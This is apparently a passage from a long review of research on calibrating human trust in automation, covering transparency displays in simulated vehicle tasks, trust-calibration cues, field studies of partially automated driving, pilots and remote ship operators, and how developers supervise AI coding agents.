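*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) used this model to design displays for a decision aid called the Recommender. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Which vehicle was better depended on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The weights of these three criteria varied by mission, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. The Recommender took all this into account and suggested a vehicle.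 The students had 25 seconds to accept the suggestion or choose the other vehicle.

| Level | What the operator sees | Display in the vehicle task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's goals and intentions | A table of the three criteria, with larger rows for those with more weight |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Bar graphs with a symbol for each condition the Recommender considered and the amount it added or subtracted |
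| 3 | The results it expects | Each vehicle's final score on each criterion, with a green border around the better one |

Each student did 100 missions with a display that stopped at Level 1 and 100 with one that covered all three levels. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. Its mistakes came from overlooking a relevant condition or misjudging a condition's effect. On the fuller display's graph, an overlooked condition, such as rain, had no symbol, and a misjudged one had the wrong number beside its symbol. Students could find these errors by comparing the graph with the map and a list of alerts. The experimenters also put harmless errors into some of the correct recommendations, so that students couldn't rely on rejecting every suggestion in which they spotted an error.

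With the fuller display, students accepted more of the Recommender's correct recommendations, decided faster, rated their workload lower and trusted the Recommender more. But they did not catch more of its wrong recommendations, although the evidence was available to them.

### Accepting right advice and catching wrong advice

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a similar result from another experiment with the same kind of task. People accepted 94% of correct recommendations with a highly transparent display and 88% with a moderately transparent one. Transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong recommendations. With the moderately transparent display, people accepted less of the correct advice when the automation was less reliable. The highly transparent display removed this difference, so its main benefit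 was to prevent disuse.

In these two experiments, explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong and also more willing to agree. People therefore accepted more right advice but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Greater willingness to agree does not explain this result by itself, because it would have made people accept more wrong advice too.

A calculation shows what people lose through this shift. Suppose the automation is right in 75 of 100 cases and people catch 70% of its mistakes with either display. Accepting 94% of correct advice instead of 88% raises *d*′, which measures how well people distinguish right from wrong advice, from 1.7 to 2.1. The last row of the table shows what would happen if people had the higher *d*′ but were no more inclined to agree than before.

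| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Errors per 100 cases | Cost if accepting wrong advice is five times as bad as rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent display | 88% | 70% | 16.5 | 46.5 |
| More transparent display | 94% | 70% | 12.0 | 42.0 |
| The same, without the extra willingness to agree | 91% | 76% | 12.4 | 36.1 |

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, the shift towards agreement is sensible because the automation is usually right. If accepting wrong advice is much worse, people would do better to use what they learn from the display to catch the automation's mistakes. When a trial reports only overall accuracy, designers can't tell which kind of error has decreased.

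The shift can also outweigh the benefit. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people using a more transparent display caught fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling them from correct ones. People may not examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. A neatly presented calculation may also look convincing even when an input is missing.

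In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people the extra information both with and without a recommendation. They expected it to help most when people had to decide without a recommendation. People did seem to study the information more closely in that case, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This result fits better with people using the information to confirm a recommendation they have already seen than with using it mainly to form their own judgement. Using it for confirmation would also help them accept correct advice more than catch mistakes.

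The 2024 vehicle experiment tested whether warning people that a particular recommendation is doubtful makes them look harder at the explanation. About half the students were told whether the Recommender was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When it was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer. The fuller display didn't help them keep more of the right advice or catch more mistakes. They apparently treated low confidence as a reason to disagree more often, without using the explanation to work out when they should.

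### When mistakes cost more

People catch more of the automation's mistakes when they have more to lose. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied the money at stake in each vehicle decision. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but were penalized for using it. When the stakes were high, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also reported a higher workload.

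Participants with the more transparent display, by contrast, used the calculator less and did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because participants saved time and the effort of checking. That is reasonable if the display gave them the same assurance as the calculator. But a designer who wants operators to catch more mistakes would be disappointed. In a real job, the checks that people skip might also be the ones that would reveal a fault the display doesn't show.

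*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that letting participants choose between low and high transparency on each mission did not improve their use of the automation. They chose high transparency on 41% of missions, more often when the mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were high. If a display shows the automation's reasoning only on request, operators may therefore not ask for it in some of the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

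Operators also need time to use an explanation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. The more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. Lee and See had already advised matching the amount of information to the time available, citing a 1996 study by Entin, Entin and Serfaty. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people who are less able to control their attention may benefit less from the extra information.

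### A test with Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators averaging about 2,590 flight hours, whereas most participants in the vehicle experiments were not professional operators. The aviators did four tasks at once in a simple computer simulation: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload from the tasks' demands. If the estimate became too high, the automation either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking.

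In two of the four ten-minute sessions, an extra panel showed the aviators the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over or return a task. In the other two, they saw only the switches for turning automation on and off. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking, monitoring the lights and anticipating events. They recommended hiding such information by default.

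The averages in their report do not support most of this. The table combines sessions in which the automation made suggestions with sessions in which it acted without user approval.

| Average result | Panel hidden | Panel visible |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 65 | 67 |
| Answers about what would happen next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Answers about what the situation meant (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
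| Workload as aviators rated it (0–100) | 61 | 61 |

Higher numbers are better in the first four rows. Unless the averages are wrong, the aviators did better with the panel on three of those measures, and only their understanding of the current situation was better with it hidden. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores before analysing them, so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Misreading those reversed scores could explain the first two contradictions but not the third, because they did not reverse the answers about coming events.

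This makes the recommendation to hide information by default hard to accept, but the experiment doesn't clearly support the panel either. The panel also let aviators change some of the automation's rules, so its effects may not have come from the explanation alone. And Vogl and colleagues did not report how often aviators accepted good suggestions or rejected bad ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a busy operator copes with an extra display than about appropriate reliance.

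Other research with experienced operators has been more encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of automated driving, soldiers' manoeuvres, nuclear plant control and ship navigation, and concludes that performance was generally better with transparency. The nuclear study is by Skraaning and Jamieson, who also questioned the lumberjack effect.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

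Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about transparency. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found benefits. Later researchers cite it, along with narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In the abstract of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human–computer interaction group, she also wrote that there was little evidence that transparency is a principle designers can apply generally, because different ways of implementing it had led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

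Failing to establish an average benefit does not show that there is none. Rajabiyazdi's conclusion covers all the studies that might be comparable to her ten, so it has to allow for real differences between displays. Suppose ten studies find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, and each result has a standard error of 0.3. If every display had the same true effect, the standard error of the average would be 0.3/√10, or about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.11 to 0.49, which would be fairly good evidence of a benefit.

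Now suppose that the true effect also varies from display to display, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average becomes

√((0.3² + 0.5²)/10) ≈ 0.18,

and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66. The average improvement is the same, but the analyst can no longer rule out zero. The effect of a new display could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.3, so a designer could not assume that adding one would help.

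These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer can depend on variation between displays. The vehicle experiments fit this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that fixed high transparency did not improve accuracy, but when they pooled their group's vehicle-management data to date, high transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Those experiments used much the same task and similar displays, so pooling them could reveal a modest effect that single experiments sometimes missed. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also found a benefit with this task, although adding feedback about misplaced trust did not increase that benefit. A meta-analysis that covers many tasks and many definitions of transparency is less likely to find a consistent effect.

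The choice of outcome may matter too. Task performance includes everything the operator does, whereas accuracy of automation use covers only whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The size of the benefit also depends on how often the automation is right. If transparency makes people accept 6% more of the correct advice and has no effect on wrong advice, it adds 5.7 correct decisions per 100 when the automation is right 95% of the time, but only 3 when it is right half the time. Transparency will therefore look less useful in an experiment that makes the automation fail often to study failures than it would in routine work.

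Designers are safer following Rajabiyazdi's caution. The vehicle experiments are good evidence that one family of displays helps people accept correct recommendations, but a different display for a different job needs its own test.

### Telling people why the automation fails

Designers can also explain the automation's weaknesses before people start using it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. The students at first thought the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had learned why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

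The explanation probably made the aid's mistakes understandable, so they seemed less of a reason to give up on it. This is useful if the aid performs better than its user, because it prevents disuse after a few visible errors, but it encourages misuse if the aid performs worse. The decision to rely on the aid depends on how often it makes errors, which users can't learn from knowing why an error happens.

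An explanation of a weakness is more useful if people can recognise the cases it affects. Suppose an aid mistakes tree shadows for people. A user who knows this can check for shadows before accepting a report of a person, and can trust the aid more in open ground. That would improve the resolution of their trust without necessarily changing its average level. Lee and See describe work by Masalonis (2000) in which training air traffic controllers on when a decision aid was more or less reliable made their trust more appropriate. In a 2000 study by Wickens and colleagues, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft positions was not completely reliable divided their attention well between the predictions and the raw data.

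The evidence is less clear for people with no training. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (May 2026) studied how 418 members of the British public judged an AI system that assessed skin lesions for signs of melanoma, a skin cancer. Each participant rated their trust in 15 of the system's predictions and estimated how accurate those predictions were. For each prediction, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result.

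Participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth had the mixed pair and also warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction even though the lesion was the same. A check before the task suggested that participants had taken in the warning.

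The warning had a limited effect. Participants who received it rated individual predictions differently from those without examples, and the groups also differed on some measures of how well those ratings matched the system's performance. Overall trust in the system did not differ significantly once the analysis controlled for existing differences, such as people's general tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference, and trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

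The set of cases participants happened to see appeared to matter much more than the introduction. It explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their case-by-case trust and the system's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But part of this result may come from how the gap is calculated. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70%, whatever they see. If the system is right in 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, the gap is 0 in the first set and 20 points in the second. The set would then explain all the variation in the gap, even though nobody had noticed a difference. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

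The warning was also hard to act on. Participants saw one fixed image of each lesion, so they couldn't find out whether rotating it would have changed the prediction. An app could run the model on several rotated and brightened copies of the photograph and show the user whether the predictions agreed.

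## Can a system detect and correct misplaced trust?

A warning given before the task can't adapt to how each person then uses the automation, and operators may stop looking at a display that is always on. Another approach is to monitor operators' choices, infer from them when trust is misplaced, and intervene only then.

### Inferring trust from choices

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a method for tasks that a person can either leave to the automation or do by hand. As in the reliance rule, let *a* be the probability that the automation succeeds and *h* the probability that the person succeeds by hand. The person's trust, *t*, is their own estimate of *a*.

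Software can't observe *t*, but the person's choice is a clue to it. Someone who leaves a task to the automation presumably expects it to do better than they would. If they would in fact do better themselves, the method classes this as overtrust. Distrust is the reverse:

overtrust: *t* > *h* and *h* > *a*

distrust: *t* < *h* and *h* < *a*

For each task, the software then does the following:

1. It estimates *a* and *h* in the present conditions.
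2. It records whether the person chooses automatic or manual.
3. If the person chose the option less likely to succeed, it flags the choice as overtrust or distrust.
4. If at least one of the previous two choices has the same flag, it shows a trust calibration cue, a short signal that prompts the person to reconsider.

A single bad choice never triggers a cue. This avoids bothering people about a slip, but a cue would come too late where one bad choice could be disastrous.

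Lee and See would call any trust above the automation's capability overtrust, but under this method, it is overtrust only when it leads to the wrong choice. A person who believes the automation is right 99% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time, gets no cue if they would be right only 70% of the time by hand.

The method can also wrongly indicate misplaced trust when a person chooses the automation for another reason, such as underestimating their own skill or being busy. Okamura and Yamada suggest accounting for factors such as workload by comparing the expected value of each option instead of its probability of success.

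### Looking for potholes

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with 70 people, who flew a simulated drone past 24 checkpoints and chose automatic or manual inspection at each one to report whether the road had potholes. Automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm. In a separate test with 32 other people, manual inspection was right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad weather.

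The weather changed every eight checkpoints. An indicator always showed the automation's current reliability, but participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct. About half of them also received cues. When the software detected misplaced trust, they saw the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea" just after pressing the button.

| Group | Number of people | Manual choices, first eight checkpoints | Next eight | Last eight |
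|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good weather; no cue | 17 | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good weather; cue | 18 | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad weather; no cue | 21 | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad weather; cue | 14 | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Without cues, people who started in good weather hardly changed their behaviour when the storm came, although they could see and hear it and the indicator showed the drop in reliability. With cues, the share of inspections they did manually rose from 19% to 50%. Okamura and Yamada think a cue can break the loop in which people's habits keep them from getting new evidence.

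The evidence is weaker for distrust. Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group but did not compare people who had cues with those who did not. In the storm, the 50% and 28% in the table differ by about two standard errors, a borderline result. In good weather, the 22% and 32% differ by less than one. Correcting distrust also had little value in this task because, in good weather, the automation was only five points more accurate than people. Reducing manual choices by ten points would raise the success rate by about half a point.

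Accuracy had more room to improve in the storm. A typical participant who inspected 28% of checkpoints by hand would be right about 58% of the time, and inspecting 50% by hand would add about six points. Someone who inspected every checkpoint by hand would be right 79% of the time, so the cue recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to overtrust.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a larger experiment that did compare groups directly. It covered only overtrust and tested four kinds of cue on 116 people. Another 78 steered the drone off course and did not finish in time. In bad weather, people without a cue chose manual inspection 22% of the time. The rate was 37% with either a red warning triangle or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, 42% with a falling tone, and 63% with the written sentence. Only the sentence was significantly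 better than no cue. Okamura and Yamada think it worked because it mentioned the choice, while the other cues were only warnings to be careful.

People who saw the sentence also distinguished potholes from intact road better than people without a cue (*d*′ of 0.92 versus 0.38). They were right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for people without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

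These results are reasonable evidence that a well-timed sentence changes reliance. They don't show that it changes trust, because neither experiment measured trust separately and participants may simply have obeyed the sentence. The experiments also had no group that received the same sentence whenever the weather turned bad, regardless of what they had chosen, so the benefit may have come from a clear message rather than from detecting misplaced trust.

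### Feedback that did not help

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* reports a less encouraging result from an experiment at the University of Western Australia. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about uninhabited vehicles. For some, feedback told them when their trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. They used the automation no more accurately than participants without feedback.

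When there are only two buttons, "This choice might not be a good idea" amounts to an instruction to press the other one. But someone told to check carefully still has to work out which advice is wrong, and may already have been checking as carefully as they could.

The tasks probably differed in the kind of mistake people made, too. In the drone task, the automation was worse than the person throughout the storm, so relying on it less was enough. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which used a similar vehicle task, a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, scattered among correct ones. Relying less does not help there, because a person who rejected ten more recommendations at random would on average catch 2.5 mistakes but discard 7.5 correct answers. In Guo and colleagues' terms, a cue can reduce reliance loss fairly easily, but reducing discrimination loss requires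 information about the particular case.

This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by giving both messages in both tasks.

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, each with advice from a simulated AI assistant. After every problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

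When these ratings showed low trust, the assistant gave reasons for its answer, and when they showed high trust, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also made them accept wrong advice less often, even though the pause gave them no information about the case. A general prompt to think can therefore work in some tasks, perhaps because people had been answering too quickly.

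However, high trust isn't necessarily overtrust. The simulated assistant was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the experiment, so a very high trust rating was usually too high. If an assistant were right 99% of the time, arguing against its answers whenever people trusted it would probably cause disuse.

### Models that estimate trust

Asking people to rate their trust after every decision would be impractical in most jobs. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) instead estimated trust and workload from behaviour, and used the estimates to decide how much information to display.

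In one simulation, participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but participants who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot that was right 70% of the time surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. At low transparency, it gave only its report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

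Akash and colleagues fitted a partially observable Markov decision process to data from 196 people. The model treated trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low, that changed from one step to the next with probabilities that depended on what the system did. It estimated trust from whether people followed the system's recommendations, and workload from how long they took to respond.

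According to the fitted model, people with high trust follow a recommendation 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time. Suppose the model puts the probability of high trust at 87%, its starting value, and the participant then rejects the robot's advice. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust falls to

(0.87 × 0.02) / (0.87 × 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 12%.

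One rejection can reverse the estimate, so "trust" in this model means little more than the latest choice. Dekker and Hollnagel criticized this kind of circularity.

Rejecting the robot's recommendation can also be sensible. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour they were still there 30% of the time. Light armour would then take 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 for heavy. A participant with only the robot's report to go on should have worn heavy armour every time. The model would have recorded this consistent policy as higher trust when the robot recommended heavy armour and lower trust when it recommended light.

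The model may still be useful for choosing a display, since that requires predicting only what people will do. Akash and colleagues tested three adaptive policies, which gave different weights to good decisions and fast responses, on two further groups of 100 and 97 people. Constant high transparency led to the best decisions but slow responses, while constant low transparency led to faster responses but the worst decisions. The adaptive policies fell between the two on both measures. They let a designer choose a compromise, but this comparison does not show whether they do better than, for example, showing the thermal images for a random half of the buildings.

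Other researchers have modelled what a person has learned instead of labelling their trust high or low. The model in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* makes decisions from remembered experiences, as a person might, and estimates how reliable that person thinks the automation is. But behaviour may not give any such model enough information. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring participants' trust ratings from the interaction alone, and none accurately identified when trust was low or high.

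### Handing the task back

A system can also intervene by temporarily returning the work to the operator, as with the ten minutes of manual engine monitoring in the flight simulation described earlier. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of timing this. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engines in the middle of the second session regardless of their performance. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures took over. A control group never took over.

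All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then had a manual period detected significantly more afterward. Since a fixed schedule also worked, the experiment does not show that the system needed to detect poor monitoring first. Detecting poor monitoring may still be worthwhile if it spares attentive operators the extra work.

This approach requires someone to know which failures the operator missed, though it does not require software to infer anyone's attitude. Experimenters know because they cause the failures. Failures are rare in a real plant, so the owner would probably have to stage some. A fixed schedule of periods without the automation avoids this problem. On the Royal Majesty, navigating without GPS for one hour per watch would have exposed the error, even though nobody suspected one.

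### When the system is wrong about itself

Okamura and Yamada's software did not have to estimate the accuracy of the automatic inspection, because the experimenters had set it. They suggest that in practice a designer could estimate *a* from the properties of the sensors and algorithms, and *h* from trial runs with users. This should work for known hazards such as fog, but it would not have worked on the Royal Majesty, where the autopilot accepted dead-reckoned positions as valid. Software that took its estimate of *a* from the autopilot would have found nothing wrong with the officers' reliance. It might even have classed an officer who navigated by Loran-C as distrustful and advised a return to the GPS.

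*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that directly judging calibration requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. Ding and colleagues' chatbot software instead starts from an unsuitable test score. When it detects a gap between trust and trustworthiness, it warns the user and sends the language model a prompt, so the score could misdirect both.

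An average value of *h* can also mislead. In the drone task, people were right an average of 83% of the time in good weather, but some were presumably more accurate than the automation's 88%. A cue to stop inspecting by hand was bad advice for those people.

A cue is itself an alert, so it also has a predictive value. Suppose trust is misplaced in 5% of an operator's choices, and the software flags 80% of those choices and 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 choices, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about 30% of the cues are right. Operators might learn to ignore them, as they do with other false alarms. Those who obeyed them would overtrust the cues instead of the automation. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) proposes limiting unnecessary cues by predicting, from a person's history with an AI system, whether they will rely on it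 for the next task. Better predictions about the person don't help, however, if the system's estimate of its own capability is wrong.

### Informing people or managing them

A system can adjust people's trust by withholding information. When the robot recommended heavy armour, one of Akash and colleagues' policies chose the least transparent display if the robot's previous recommendation had been right and the participant probably had high trust and a low workload. The policy chose this display because it was the most likely to keep trust high.

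There is a case for hiding the thermal images. When the robot recommended heavy armour, following it added 7 seconds and ignoring it added 17 on average, so high trust served the participant's interests, and the simpler display saved time. But participants did not choose this trade-off, and the images would have let them catch the robot's mistakes. A company could use the same method to get people to follow its product's advice more often, by rewarding the policy for compliance instead of good decisions.

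Benk and Sokol describe a standard from research on automation, under which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a display that hides evidence to keep trust high is manipulative even if the resulting level of trust is right. A cue that directs people to the reason for concern, such as "Heavy rain: automatic inspection is now right half the time", meets the standard much better than a bare instruction to choose differently. Designers can also tell operators that the display adapts and let them open the full version at any time. Ding and colleagues' software is partly open in this way, because it shows users its estimates of their trust and of the chatbot's trustworthiness, so that they can at least dispute them.

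## Do the findings hold for deployed systems and AI agents?

Most of the evidence on displays, explanations and cues comes from people who used an unfamiliar system for an hour or two and lost at most a few points or dollars when it failed. Operators at work may supervise the same automation for years, see it fail only a handful of times, and answer to an employer for the results.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

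In the 2024 vehicle experiment on transparency, each student encountered about 50 automation mistakes in 200 missions. An operator who handles 100 cases a day with automation that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would need 500 working days to encounter that many. A display that helps people who expect a mistake every few minutes may be much less helpful to an operator who last saw a mistake ten working days ago.

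Real losses are also hard to reproduce in studies. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice, several of which only described the situation as risky. Just one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors. After the errors, trust ratings fell more than reliance did. Six studies can't establish a pattern, but the result fits Patton and Wickens's finding that trust ratings change more than dependence does.

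Participants also tend to work alone, whereas operators have colleagues, procedures and training. These can correct one person's misplaced trust or spread it, as when the second officer of the Royal Majesty assured the master that he had seen a buoy.

### Drivers of partially automated cars

Partially automated cars provide some of the best evidence from ordinary use. They steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with a total of 1,482 participants, that compared driving with and without this automation. Nineteen of the studies were conducted on real roads and 22 in simulators.

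| Outcome | Samples | Change with automation on (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, simulators | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, and the increase did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which drivers have good reason to check while supervising the automation, but they also looked more often at other things off the road.

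Other activities, such as texting, clearly increased only in the simulators. The results from real roads are compatible with either no increase or a small one. Drivers may feel freer to pick up a phone when they can't hit anyone, so a simulator could exaggerate this kind of misuse. The comparison is uncertain, though, because it rests on three simulator samples whose results varied widely. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies that found no effect on other activities were less likely to be published.

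Average workload was about the same with and without automation, so supervising a car does not seem to be less work than driving it. But when drivers had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as more demanding.

A few of the road studies followed people for weeks or months, but they were small and their results conflict. Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on a phone, but were no more likely to do other visual tasks overall. Reagan and colleagues recorded ten drivers for four weeks and found that automation increased phone handling in the second part of the driving but not in the first. Dunn and colleagues found that automation was associated with looking away more and doing more other activities in a group of 30, but with neither in a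 group of 120.

The mixed results suggest that experience with automation does not affect all drivers the same way. Letting drivers choose when to use the automation may also matter, and experiments usually don't give them that choice. Cooper and colleagues followed 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found that they were more distracted when told to use the automation than when they decided when to use it.

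Vasta and Biondi write that an experimenter rode in the car in all other studies. That was probably true of most of the short drives, but it can hardly be true of studies that recorded people for a year. An experimenter in the car would discourage texting, so the short drives may understate how much people text when they drive alone.

The road studies support the laboratory finding that people monitor working automation less closely, but they don't show whether drivers trusted it too much. As Moray argued, looking less often at a reliable system can be sensible. US guidelines for in-car devices treat single glances of more than two seconds as a sign of dangerous distraction, but the pooled figure for looking away combines many measures and doesn't show how often drivers looked away for that long.

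### Pilots whose instruments disagree

Professional operators may rely on a system because their employer requires it. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and private pilots described times when information sources in the cockpit conflicted. The most common conflicts were about weather, typically between a certified panel instrument and an uncertified app on a portable device.

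Most of the pilots trusted the certified system because they considered it accurate, reliable and up to date and knew where its information came from. Most also acted on it and gave three reasons: they trusted it, they had been trained and were required to use it, and it showed the more hazardous situation.

Only the first of these reasons is trust. A pilot who follows the certified display because the rules require it may rely on it correctly without judging it, and a better confidence display would change little. The certificate is also a category of the kind Lee and See describe in their analogic route to trust. It lets pilots benefit from tests they could not run themselves.

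The third reason can be sound even when a pilot doubts the source. Suppose flying into a storm is 100 times as bad as a needless detour. The pilot should take the detour whenever the chance of a storm is above 1%, so even a fairly unreliable warning may be worth following.

The survey asked the pilots to recall past events and could not check which source had been right. It is good evidence that training and rules influence reliance, but not that the pilots' reliance was appropriate.

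### Ships supervised from the shore

An operator ashore gets almost all their information about a ship from a display. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. In one proposal, a single operator would supervise up to six ships in quiet waters and spend about ten minutes an hour on each. A ship travelling at 12 knots would cover ten nautical miles in the 50 minutes between checks. But according to the review, current interfaces barely support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed ship.

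Designers have proposed many displays for this work. Some colour nearby ships by collision risk, and others name the navigation rule behind a manoeuvre and score how well the manoeuvre complies with it. But many exist only as sketches, prototypes or computer simulations, and the review found little evidence from ships in operation. It also found that explanations improved operators' understanding more consistently than their trust, and that extra transparency did not always improve situation awareness. These results don't fully support the review's conclusion that such displays improve trust calibration.

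A simulator can encourage trust. In one study in the review, 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust, yet many kept trusting compromised systems at first, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned the set-up. Participants in other experiments may likewise assume that the experimenter has given them working equipment, so laboratory results may overstate how readily people trust automation at sea.

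Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares recommend that anyone arguing that a ship is safe say whether the evidence comes from a design concept, a simulator, a field trial or monitoring in service. The same labels would be useful for most displays that human-factors researchers have tested.

### How people supervise AI agents

Many people have quickly become supervisors of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has fixed a bug. Its user sets the goal, may approve some steps, and judges the result. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 31% of developers said they used agents in 2025, and 59% said so in a smaller survey in April 2026.

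Users mostly check an agent's work after it is finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents in real time. Dhanorkar et al. suggest this was because the developers gave the agents small tasks that they finished quickly. A glance at the finished work may be enough for such tasks, but reviewing gets harder as tasks grow longer.

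*SWE-chat* (2026), by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, uses records of real sessions to show how often people step in. Users of the coding agent Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for instance by objecting to what it had done. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code, so these users were not just accepting whatever they received. But their objections show only that they noticed some problems. Code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people alone.

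Experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic, new users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience.

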